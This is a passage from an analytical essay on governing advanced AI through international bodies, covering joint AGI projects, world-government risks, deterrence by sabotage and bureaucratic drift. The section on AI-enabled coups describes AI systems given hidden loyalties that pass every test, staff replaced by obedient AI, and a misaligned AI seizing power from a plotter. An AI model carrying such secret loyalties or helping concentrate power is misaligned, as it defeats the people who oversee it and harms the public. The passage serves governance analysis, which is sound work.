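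Bureaucracy could also make the project lose its lead or mishandle a dangerous system. Forethought would limit this by letting the United States run the project day to day and giving other countries influence over only a few decisions. That would probably make the project faster, but it would also weaken the main reason for having partners, because the American government could do a great deal of harm through daily operations without needing their votes.

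In Forethought's earlier *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson found the question very unclear but guessed that a single Western project would be worse than several, because it would concentrate power. This is consistent with the later case for a coalition, which might still be the least bad form of a single project, but its supporters have to show why competing projects would be worse.

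### The countries left out

Only about 9% of the world's people live in the nine founding countries. Forethought calls this unrepresentative and unjust, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give anyone outside the United States a real say. It also argues that most of the gain comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one person to a hundred million increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone alive increases it only about tenfold.

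That argument is reasonable as a measure of how varied moral views are, but it is much less convincing as an answer to people who would have to live under a government they never chose. A person in Nigeria would have no more say in a government that represented 760 million foreigners than in one that represented a single foreigner.

Forethought also worries that including everyone could make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. But answers to a general question are weak evidence of how a country's representatives would vote, and even 31% is not reassuring.

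China could join the project, race against it or try to stop it. Joining would be unattractive because China would be investing in a project in which the United States held most of the votes. Hadshar and Davidson note that a larger American lead might reduce the pressure to race but might also prompt China to speed up. Forethought acknowledges that countries outside the project might steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack data centres if they expected the project to rule them.

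Generous benefits and credible promises are meant to prevent this. The threat of losing AI-related trade might work against a small country. But China has its own chips and AI companies, and if AI came to do most of the world's work, cutting off that trade would look like an attempt to ruin China's economy. The project promising to respect China's sovereignty might also soon be able to break that promise without consequences.

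To make the promise believable, the project would have to give China some protection before superintelligence existed, such as inspectors in the project's data centres or a veto over military uses. But Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. Without such protection, the Chinese government would have good reason to act while it still could.

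## The case against a single global body

China's reason to fear a joint AGI project is a version of an old objection to world government, that nobody could resist it if it became a tyranny. Some other opponents of a central body doubt that a single institution would work well, and the American government rejects outside control of its AI industry. These two objections apply even to a modest inspectorate set up now, while the fear of tyranny applies mainly to a body strong enough to govern during or after a singularity.

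### The fear of a world tyranny

Immanuel Kant thought that reason pointed towards a world republic of free and equal citizens, but in practice he preferred a voluntary league of states. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he warned that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a single power over the whole world would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) points out that Kant feared both an all-powerful world government and a powerless one.

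Some scholars think Kant objected only to a world state created by conquest. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that Kant believed most states began in violence and could still reform themselves, so the danger must come from the world state itself. On Fang's reading, states improve when citizens discuss public affairs openly. Rulers tolerate this because they need industry and trade, which require some freedom, to compete with their rivals. A world ruler would have no rivals, and citizens would lose interest in a government so remote from their lives.

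The economist Bryan Caplan reached a similar conclusion from the history of the twentieth century. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he asks why the main totalitarian regimes did not last. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, though millions starved under them, so Caplan doubts that failed policies ended their systems. He thinks the weak point was succession. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev's reforms went further than he intended.

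Caplan thinks new leaders often softened totalitarian regimes because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide the difference by closing its borders, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but a closed country learns little from others and falls behind, until foreign powers can overthrow it at little risk. Under a totalitarian world government, officials would have no better country to compare theirs with, and the government could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it.

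Technology might also solve the succession problem. Caplan worries about brain scans that could expose secret doubters within the ruling party, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. AI systems that reliably followed a dead leader's instructions might serve the same purpose. Caplan is less worried about better surveillance, which he thinks would add little because these regimes could already suppress ordinary dissidents.

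Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years, and then last at least another thousand, at 5%. If the number of countries does not fall, he lowers this to 0.1%, and if it falls to one, he raises it to 25%. He admits that these numbers involve guesswork. If those were the only two possibilities, his figures would imply a probability x of a single world state, where

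0.25x + 0.001(1 − x) = 0.05

which gives x ≈ 20%.

If lasting totalitarianism would be as bad as extinction, these guesses imply that replacing today's countries with a single government would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points. Caplan suspects that totalitarianism might be worse. Most respondents in the 2023 survey of AI researchers put the whole risk of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, so even eliminating it would not be enough. Someone who thought extinction was likely without a world government could reach the opposite conclusion, and Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would then be the lesser evil.

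An inspectorate for AI would not reduce the number of countries, so Caplan's 25% doesn't apply to it directly. But he worries that a limited body might expand its powers. He imagines a global environmental agency that ends up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental rules affect the whole economy. A body that controlled computing power could gain similar control over domestic policy if AI came to do most of the world's work.

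The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people could not escape a bad world government by moving abroad. This argument partly applies to a body that governed only AI. People could still move to a country with different taxes or schools, but not to one with different AI rules.

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks the danger of such a regime somewhat below the most pressing problems, because the regime would have to take several unlikely steps, first dominating much of the world and then entrenching itself. But whoever captured a world government would already dominate much of the world.

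Caplan's argument is weakest where it assumes that many rival countries will remain if nobody founds a world government. Bostrom suggested in *What is a Singleton?* that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan answered that modern communications make it highly implausible that the first country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. That is reasonable for ordinary inventions, but during a fast intelligence explosion, rivals might learn the secret and still be too late to use it.

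Rivalry between countries might also protect people less than it used to. Kant argued that rulers needed free and educated subjects to keep up with neighbouring countries. If AI did nearly all the work, a dictator could keep up without such subjects.

### Whether one institution would work well

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) leaves tyranny aside and examines whether one institution would govern AI better than several. It treats centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most of world trade, while hundreds of separate treaties cover the environment.

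| Criterion | Historical case | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with the WTO's rules | One body |
| Efficiency | Hundreds of environmental agreements each require meetings and reports, which poorer countries struggle to afford | One body |
| Speed | In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in 8 months, but talks among 125 parties that began in 1986 took 91 months | Several bodies |
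| Brittleness | Companies had undue influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic | Several bodies, if they are well designed |
| Breadth against depth | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval | Several bodies |
| Choice of forum | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to the WTO over poorer countries' protests, but campaigners also left a stalled forum to win a ban on landmines | Either |
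| Coordination | The treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of gases that warm the climate | Either |

The trade-off between broad membership and strict rules is probably the hardest of these problems for AI. The United States and China may refuse to join a body with strict rules, but weakening the rules to bring them in may leave the body with no power over them. Cihon and colleagues suggest splitting off smaller agreements, such as testing standards for autonomous weapons, which the leading powers might accept even if they refused a complete package.

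A single global body may be brittle, meaning that it could break rather than adapt when circumstances change. Because it handles many issues, its failure would do more damage, and companies that want to influence it have only one institution to lobby. It may also survive without being useful and block attempts to create something better. Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Their remedies include regular renegotiation and rules that expire unless members renew them.

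They still think a central body could be beneficial if it is well designed and has a limited set of related tasks, and they recommend watching whether existing institutions contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps. That was sensible advice in 2020, but it depends on having time to watch. The conflict between the ozone treaty and climate policy began in 1987, and governments took almost thirty years to agree on a correction.

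### The American position

At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said "We totally reject global governance of AI". Free Malaysia Today reported that the United States still joined 85 other countries in signing the summit's statement. The statement contained only voluntary measures. The United States had refused to sign the previous summit's statement because it thought regulation might hold innovation back. In a separate declaration with India, it promised an approach friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation.

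American voters can remove a president who regulates AI badly, but not the officials of an international body. Other members might also use the body to slow American companies down while their own caught up. And if AI leads to new medicines and faster growth, delaying it would make everyone wait longer for those benefits.

The argument about voters also applies to control by the United States, however. Kenyans cannot vote out an American president either, though a dangerous model from California could harm people in Nairobi. National control protects the sovereignty of countries that build frontier AI much better than that of countries that are only affected by it.

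President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would not stifle AI, which he said the United States would now call "super intelligence". An Indian Express opinion column, *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, notes that India had also stayed out of the Finnish-Norwegian call for oversight the day before. The column compares AI with the UN's work on cyberattacks, where governments endorsed 11 norms of responsible behaviour. They remain voluntary, and attackers still hit critical infrastructure.

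A week later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

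The United States is more willing to deal with China directly. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange to follow by November, Axios reported. China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. These talks include the two countries that matter most and could prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis. But neither the dialogue nor the accord lets foreign inspectors into an AI company, so each government would still rely largely on its own spies to learn whether the other was racing ahead.

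### Several specialised bodies

Opponents of a central body still have to explain what would happen if one company or country pulled far ahead of everyone else. The least radical alternative is to divide the work among specialised bodies, with one tracking chips, another setting safety standards and another handling weapons. Cihon and colleagues note that such a system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once.

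Having several bodies guards against failure only if they can replace one another. Suppose there were five, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. If any one of them could do the whole job, the chance of complete failure would be 1 in 100,000. If each had a different essential task, the chance that at least one task went undone would be 41%, compared with 10% for a single, equally reliable body.

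If one developer pulled ahead, no specialised body would have the authority to deal with every consequence. Supporters of specialised bodies can answer that none would need to, because a group of states could cut off the leader's supply of new chips without waiting for a world agreement. Cihon and colleagues point out that controls on computing power would affect almost every use of AI. This answer is strongest before the leader has all the chips it needs.

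### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could block unsafe products. It would also promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom describes this as an improved version of the status quo and says he doesn't hold the view with great conviction.

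The model relies on property rights because courts and investors already know how to protect them, whereas a new international institution would be untested. Chinese investors could own part of an American company, which might give China less reason to race or to attack. Rich and powerful people everywhere would also have a reason to resist a government seizure of the company, since they would lose money. A UN-run project would represent more people, but Bostrom doubts that today's powerful governments and funders would support it. He also thinks it would be slow and, with staff from nearly 200 countries, would struggle to keep secrets.

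Bostrom argues that his model would share the benefits more equally than an American national project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans, 4.2% of the world's people, shared a national project equally and nobody else had anything, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the figure for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. The improvement is small, and a person too poor to buy shares would depend on taxes, charities or a government fund in either case.

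Owning shares in a company is also different from controlling it. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some a thousand. If founders held 1% of the shares, each with a thousand votes, and everyone else held shares with one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too. But founders who already control a company have little reason to agree to that.

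In one version of the model, governments deliberately help a single company pull ahead by subsidising it and hindering its competitors. To address the danger, Bostrom would have investors in many countries own the company and the host government regulate it. Some of its data centres could be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. He also mentions a switch that several parties could use together to disable the most important hardware.

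These protections would have to work before the company or its host gained a decisive strategic advantage. Shares are valuable because courts can enforce shareholders' rights, and courts depend on a government stronger than the company. If the company's AI could defeat every government, foreign shareholders would receive only what the company's controllers chose to give them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

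In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states to sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one state control over the others. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, go on to missile strikes on data centres and power plants. Knowing this, no state would try to dominate the rest.

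States could make this deterrence more stable by announcing in advance what they would attack and why, and by leaving their AI projects open to monitoring and disruption. They might also install jointly controlled off-switches. AI could then continue to improve at a similar pace in each country, without a world authority.

Nuclear deterrence discourages states from using weapons they already have, whereas deterrence by sabotage has to stop a state from finishing an AI project, so rivals must notice the danger and act in time. If rivals needed a month to detect an intelligence explosion and another month to disable the data centres, they would be too late to stop one that took six weeks. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be especially hard to detect.

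Supporters can reply that rivals would attack a project that looked dangerous before they had proof. That would make the threat more effective but also make war by mistake more likely. A large training run for a medical model and one for a military model may look much the same from outside. A state that expected an attack would also have good reason to hide its computers or protect them with nuclear threats.

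A multi-sovereign version from 2026 is meant to solve these problems by bringing back a central body. An international organisation would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI in a few secure sites and coordinate development there. The organisation and each participating state could monitor the work and stop it. In an extreme case, a state could intervene alone. This version also addresses a gap in ordinary deterrence, under which two states with equally good AI might still compete to automate their factories and armies, and the faster one could pull ahead.

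If any state or the organisation itself tried to seize power, the others could switch off its AI. This is a better safeguard than votes on a board, provided the switches still work against a superintelligence. But giving everyone a switch would make the system unreliable. If 20 states each had an independent 2% chance a year of stopping the work for a bad reason, the chance that at least one did so would be about 33% a year. Requiring several states to act together would make such shutdowns rarer, but would also make it easier for a would-be dictator to block a justified shutdown by winning over a few states.

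### If there is no singularity to govern

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether such powerful institutions are needed at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. An advance in the laboratory has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to be reorganised around it.

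Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI does not automatically bring more power, since people decide what a system may do and can monitor and restrict it. They would rather strengthen society's defences against many kinds of misuse than restrict advanced AI to a few trusted organisations. They argue that such a restriction would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. A global body with a monopoly on AGI would be an extreme example of such a restriction.

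If one company pulled far ahead, some opponents of a single global body would expect its lead to turn into economic or military power slowly, giving competitors and governments time to respond. This argument is persuasive for hospitals, courts and factories, but less so for AI research, because an AI company can use a new model on the day it finishes training it. Claude, for example, already writes most of Anthropic's code. The company would still need experiments, computing power and, for now, people.

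Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, takes a middle position. He argues that no past change, including the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons, was a true singularity, because institutions eventually adapted to each. This is useful evidence about how societies cope with new technology, but none of those technologies could do the research needed to improve itself.

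Makrehchi suggests watching for five signs that AI has stopped being normal:

- simple trends no longer predict what new models can do
- AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight
- harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it
- computing power, energy and data no longer limit progress
- changes overwhelm jobs, schools and laws within months instead of years

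METR's findings at Anthropic are partial evidence of the second sign. Makrehchi thinks ordinary laws and standards can deal with most uses of AI, but for the most dangerous systems he recommends capability thresholds, independent audits, shutdown mechanisms and international coordination. This is close to what supporters of an inspectorate want.

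## Why a powerful body might come to serve itself

Audits and shutdown mechanisms need an organisation to run them, and the people who run an organisation don't always want what its founders wanted. The lasting world tyranny that Caplan describes is the extreme case, but international bodies already stray from their purposes in smaller ways. These bodies depend on their members for money and on large numbers of people to do the work, whereas a body that governed during or after a singularity might need neither if AI did most of its work.

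### The chain from voters to officials

When one person acts on behalf of another, the two rarely want exactly the same things, and the one doing the work usually knows more about it. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues apply the idea to international organisations in *Delegation under anarchy*, the opening chapter of a 2006 book. They define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can take back.

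An agent can shirk, which means doing as little work as possible, as when an AI inspector avoids a difficult data centre. It can also steer policy towards its own preferences, which Hawkins and colleagues call slippage, as when an inspector approves a dangerous model because he thinks the rules are too strict.

How far an organisation can serve its own interests depends on more than its founding treaty. Hawkins and colleagues separate discretion, the freedom that members deliberately grant, from autonomy, the freedom that remains after members have applied all their controls. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for particular results.

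The staff of a global AI body would be four steps removed from voters. Voters choose a government (except in dictatorships), the government appoints delegates, the delegates choose a director, and the director manages the staff. If each step preserved 90% of what the people before it wanted (an invented figure), the staff would carry out about 66% of what voters wanted.

Members also have little reason to watch the body closely. Suppose 100 countries share its costs equally, and it is about to waste $50 million. A $2 million investigation that prevented the waste would save the members $48 million overall, but a country that paid for it alone would spend $2 million to save $500,000. Each country would rather another one paid, and the problem gets worse as membership grows.

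Officials may even influence how much freedom they get. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) points out that officials of existing bodies regularly help states design new ones, and are sometimes left to act freely even when they openly oppose what the states want. States allow this because they need the officials' expertise. Most governments have few people who understand frontier AI, so they would probably rely even more on outside experts when designing an AI body.

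### Whether officials expand their own organisations

In *Staff Growth in International Organizations* (2003), the economists Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu looked for signs of self-interest in the staff numbers of international organisations. They reasoned that if a body's tasks stay the same, its staff should grow no faster than its membership, and probably more slowly, since countries that join later tend to be smaller. They collected 817 yearly figures for 27 organisations between 1950 and 2001.

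In a study of 24 organisations, staff grew by an average of 3.2% a year and membership by 2.5%. In a regression that allowed for some changes in the organisations' tasks, having 10% more members was associated with having about 14% more staff.

This is only weak evidence of empire-building. Staff and membership both rose over half a century, and once the economists allowed for that shared trend, staff no longer grew significantly faster than membership. Larger organisations also need more coordination, since ten officials form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

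Some bodies were given more work. The IAEA's staff more than tripled between 1964 and 2000, while its membership rose by less than 60%. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a lot of new inspection work after 1970, and the study did not adjust for that.

Vaubel and colleagues cite earlier research that is more suggestive. Lending by the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries grew faster just before donors were due to replenish it. The size of the International Monetary Fund's staff did not depend on how serious its members' payments problems were. Officials at several international bodies also earned at least 50% more after tax than comparable officials at home, though a body may have to pay well to persuade people to move abroad. An AI inspectorate that behaved similarly might report more dangers in the months before a budget vote.

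### How conscientious officials can defeat their own purpose

In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), the political scientists Barnett and Finnemore think self-interest is only part of the explanation. They object that principal-agent analysis requires researchers to assume what officials want. In their account, officials can damage a mission they believe in, because the rules and expertise that give an organisation its authority also narrow what its staff notice.

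Expertise gives officials the power to classify. International officials helped define who counts as a refugee and what counts as development, and an AI body's officials would help define which AI models count as dangerous. Such powers tend to spread. Barnett and Finnemore describe how training a country's police leads to reforming its courts and prisons, since trained police need somewhere to send criminals. The courts then need lawyers, and the lawyers need a code of law. Each step is reasonable, but together they remake the country's legal system.

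Barnett and Finnemore identify five ways in which an organisation's culture can turn it against its own goals.

| Mechanism | What happens | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules become ends | Staff fit the mission to the procedures they already have | UN officials held elections in divided countries even when these were premature |
| Universal rules | Staff apply one remedy everywhere | The International Monetary Fund prescribed budget cuts in Asia that it had used in Latin America |
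| Exceptions become normal | Small departures from a rule add up until nobody sees them as departures | The UN refugee agency gradually accepted riskier returns |
| Insulation | Specialists hear little criticism from outside and stop noticing facts that don't fit | The World Bank described Lesotho as a country with just the problems the bank could solve |
| Clashing cultures | Departments pursue different versions of the mission | UN staff in Bosnia had to protect civilians without taking sides |

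The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to abandon the mission. Before 1980 it regarded sending refugees home as one of three lasting solutions, along with settling them in the country they had fled to or in a third country. Return had to be safe and voluntary, because the central principle of refugee law forbids forcing people back into danger.

According to the critics whom Barnett and Finnemore cite, UNHCR then gradually lowered this barrier. In its manuals and resolutions, it began to weigh refugees' protection against other goals, such as building peace. Each departure from the old standard made the next seem smaller, and refugees went home against their will more often.

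UNHCR's departments also disagreed about what the agency was for. Lawyers in its Protection Division insisted on refugees' rights. The regional bureaus were more willing to risk returning refugees to their home countries if it might satisfy member governments or help a peace agreement.

An AI inspectorate could drift in much the same way. It might shorten its tests once because a developer urgently needed to fix a security flaw, then again for a competitor, until the short test became standard. Inspectors hired later might not know that their predecessors had considered the short test dangerous. If AI progress were ten times as fast, requests for exceptions would come faster too.

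Barnett and Finnemore chose cases in which something went wrong, so their cases illustrate these mechanisms but do not show how common the mechanisms are. They also knew of no study of how exceptions become normal in international organisations, and took the idea from research on the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

### Bodies that served their purpose

Organisational culture can also make officials behave well, as Barnett and Finnemore acknowledge. The World Health Organization led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, which still infected millions of people a year in the 1960s. The UN helped to end colonial rule by making it illegitimate, even though some of its most powerful members had colonies.

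A case from 2003 is closer to the work of an AI inspectorate. The American government claimed that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Two weeks before the United States invaded, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of this, and the American government's own investigators later concluded that the inspectors had been right. The agency resisted its most powerful member, though it could not prevent the war.

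How tightly members control a body does not seem to explain such conduct. *More control-less agency slack?* compared eight major international organisations, measuring how tightly members controlled the staff and how inclined the staff were to evade control. Staff were sometimes obedient under loose control and disobedient under tight control. Eight organisations are too few to settle the matter, but the people a body hires and the habits they learn may matter as much as supervision.

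### Capture by a state or by companies

A body can also betray its purpose by serving someone else. Hawkins and colleagues note that critics accuse international organisations of being runaway bureaucracies, tools of powerful states and double agents working for outsiders. Self-interested staff would want a larger budget or an easier life, a dominant state would want findings that suited its foreign policy, and outside companies would want rules they could easily meet.

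Powerful states can capture an international body in many ways. They can threaten to stop funding it, place their own citizens in important jobs, or supply the intelligence that other members have to rely on. By long custom, an American leads the World Bank and a European leads the International Monetary Fund, though both have members worldwide. An AI body would be especially vulnerable to capture because so much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. An American government could offer inspectors excellent access to Chinese projects but much worse access to its own.

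AI companies can bypass the member governments and influence officials directly. They employ most of the experts and pay far more than the UN does, so an inspector who hoped to work for one might avoid offending it. They also control the evidence. Anthropic, for example, redacted part of METR's evidence.

A regulator may also depend on a company because the company understands the product better. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In a joint AGI project, the contractors would understand the system better than anyone on the board.

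A remedy for one of these faults can make another worse. Letting members cut the budget restrains the staff but strengthens the member that pays most. Secure jobs and guaranteed funding protect officials from government pressure but leave them freer to serve their own interests or those of a future employer. Founders therefore need to decide which fault they fear most, and the answer may change as the body becomes more powerful.

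### When people can no longer refuse

So far, all these organisations, like national rulers, have needed people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power and wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament. The soldiers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Needing many accomplices also makes a plot hard to keep secret. Suppose each person involved has an independent 1% chance of refusing or warning others. If the plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that they all go along is about 0.004%, while for ten people it is about 90%. Real accomplices influence one another, so large plots succeed more often than this suggests. But a leader who could replace 990 of the 1,000 with AI would still have a far better chance.

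Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They write mainly about national governments and AI companies, but the three mechanisms they describe could also work inside a global body.

In the simplest case, AI systems are openly loyal to one leader. The director of a global body might replace people with AI systems designed to obey only him, automating inspections, legal work and security one department at a time and citing efficiency each time. The members might notice only when they gave an order that the director opposed and found that no one would carry it out.

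AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Someone who helps train a system could make it behave normally in every test but serve them when the right moment came. An engineer, a contractor or a government's spies could do this without the director's knowledge. If AI systems later did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and people would have few chances to discover it. An international board gives little protection if its members all rely on the same corrupted system.

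The third mechanism is exclusive access. A few insiders might be able to use an AI that is far better than any other at hacking, designing weapons, planning and persuasion. They could start by discrediting rivals or reading other governments' messages, then build up power until they could seize control openly. A body with a monopoly on frontier AI would create this opportunity by design, because nobody outside it would have a comparable system for defense.

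AI staff would solve the principal-agent problem between the director and the staff, but worsen the one between the member states and the director. They might not want promotion or a larger budget, and they would do what the director wanted more reliably than people do. But the member states rely partly on the chance that staff would disobey an improper order or warn a government about it. A perfectly obedient staff would do neither, leaving the members without that protection against a director who had turned against them.

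A director who used AI to seize power could also be wrong about whom the AI obeyed, and the body founded to control AI could then lose control of it. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power this way makes it very easy for a misaligned AI to take that power. The plotter has to trust the AI with the takeover and can't easily use people to check it.

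How serious this risk is depends on what the body has. An inspectorate with a few hundred staff and no frontier AI of its own could become lazy or biased, but it could hardly take power by force. The risk is most serious for a joint project, which would have the most capable AI from the start. A body enforcing a ban falls in between, because it would know where all the important chips were but would leave the use of force to its members.

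### Whether members could take their power back

Many people would argue that states created international organisations and can still control them. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that controlling an international body is not inherently harder than controlling a national bureaucracy. An international body's members fund it, own the land its offices stand on, and can leave.

The staffing figures support this. Among organisations with long enough records, staff grew by about 4.6% a year before 1985 and 1.2% a year afterwards. Vaubel and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to the United States, which cut its payments to several organisations and left UNESCO, the UN's education and science body. Between 1985 and 1999, UNESCO's staff fell from 3,171 to 2,348, and the staff of the UN's food and agriculture agency fell from 6,951 to 4,072. Unlike most of the economists' other results, the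 effect of American withdrawal was still clear after they allowed for long-term trends.

But this is mainly evidence that the largest contributor has control, since a small contributor such as Barbados could stop paying with little effect on the body. Unless several large contributors act together, the power that keeps officials in check is therefore much the same power that lets a dominant state capture them.

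Threatening to withhold money restrains the body only while it needs its members' contributions. An inspectorate with no income of its own would always need them. A joint project that sold AI services worldwide might soon earn more than its members paid in, and could then ignore the threat.

A government has power over an organisation with data centres on its territory as long as its police can walk in and switch off the electricity. They could do this if the organisation had only ordinary guards, but perhaps not if its AI could disable their communications or defend the building with robots. This power also gives host countries an advantage over others. If most of the data centres were in Texas, the American government could shut them down, while Kenya or Germany would have to ask it to.

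A member's departure hurts a body only if the member takes something valuable with it. The Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines, which would hurt at least until the project had enough chips or could make its own. If the body controlled the only advanced AI, a small country that left would lose access to medicines and other benefits and would still be unable to resist the body's power. Under the draft treaty to ban superintelligence, a country that left could also still be attacked if other states believed it was building superintelligence.

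All three kinds of pressure take time. The cuts at UNESCO and the food agency took place over fourteen years, while an intelligence explosion might give the body a decisive advantage within months. But if progress is slow and the project keeps needing foreign chips, members could probably still correct a body that misbehaved.

Otherwise governments would have to act early, before they had clear proof that anything was wrong. They would be reluctant to close a project that had just begun to cure diseases and make them rich. Once they could no longer close the project, the body would not be their agent by Hawkins and colleagues' definition, because they could not take back the authority they had granted.

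## Rules meant to keep the body serving humanity

If members may one day be unable to take back the authority they give a central body, they have to limit that authority before granting it, and agree on what the limits are for. "Humanity's interest" might mean what most living people want or what would be best for everyone who will ever live, and a body could please the living by using up resources that later generations would need. Nobody can settle such questions to everyone's satisfaction, so much of the argument is about who has the right to decide them.

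### Who may speak for humanity

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when a global body has a right to rule, rather than when people merely believe it does. They object to the common answer that states must have agreed to create it, because many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no right to consent for them. Requiring every state to agree would also give each tyranny a veto.

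Consent from democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy often can't realistically refuse. It would suffer serious harm outside the World Trade Organization (WTO), and probably far greater harm outside a body that controlled the only advanced AI. Democratic governments also tend to neglect foreigners, who cannot vote them out.

A worldwide democracy would give those foreigners a say. Buchanan and Keohane think the conditions for one do not exist, because the world has no political community that regularly debates its common problems. A federation of today's states would also include many undemocratic ones.

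Their own standard is less demanding than justice, since people disagree too much about what justice requires. Democracies that respect rights must keep consenting to the body. The body must not persist in violating basic human rights, must do its job about as well as any feasible alternative, and must broadly follow its own procedures and goals. A body that falls short on any of these three conditions might still be legitimate if the alternatives were bad enough. Outsiders must also be able to get enough information to judge whether the body meets the standard and to challenge its aims.

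An AI inspectorate could meet this standard. A joint project with a monopoly on frontier AI would find it harder, because it would have to keep its models and methods secret. The test of doing better than the alternatives would also be too easy for the project to pass, because it would have forbidden most of them. Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies that need states' consent for their major actions, and a body with superintelligence might not need that consent.

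Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy. One of its arguments is that most beings whose interests matter are future people, animals or digital minds, and neither arrangement would represent them. This lack of representation is a good reason to protect those beings in some other way, but it does little to justify leaving out billions of living people who can speak for themselves.

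Future people could not simply have votes in proportion to their numbers. If humanity lasts another 100,000 years with ten billion births a century, ten trillion more people will be born, over a thousand for everyone now alive. A guardian who cast their votes would win every decision, and nobody could ask future people whether the guardian was right. It would be safer to give the guardian the power to delay decisions that later people could not undo. But guardians are easy to remove. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse after one five-year term.

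### Votes when people can be copied

One person, one vote works because no government can produce adult voters at will. Digital people, meaning AI systems or simulated minds that the law treats as persons, would change that. If a country of ten million doubled its population every month by copying its digital citizens, it would have over ten billion voters after ten months and could outvote the rest of the world. Forethought notes that artificial wombs and child-rearing robots could also make populations grow quickly, though presumably more slowly than copying.

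Denying digital people the vote would remove the incentive to copy them to gain votes, but it would permanently exclude beings who might be conscious. The rules could instead divide one vote among an original and all its copies. That seems fair when the copies are made but less fair ten years later, when they may disagree with one another as much as other people do.

Giving each country one vote would also make copying pointless. But Iceland would have more than 800 times as much voting power per person as the United States, and a country could gain votes by splitting in two.

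Forethought therefore recommends fixed votes, with more for larger countries. It acknowledges that the votes could eventually become very disproportionate to population. Suppose two countries each start with 100 million people and ten votes, and one grows to a billion people while the other stays the same. Each citizen of the larger country then has a tenth as much say as a citizen of the smaller one. England had this problem before 1832, when the almost deserted borough of Old Sarum elected two members of parliament and Manchester elected none.

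One compromise would adjust the weights for population but limit how much any country's weight could rise in a decade. The weights would eventually reflect ordinary growth, but a country would gain little by suddenly making many copies of digital beings. Someone would still have to decide which digital beings to include in the census, and every country that had created many would want them counted.

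### The votes in the Intelsat for AGI draft

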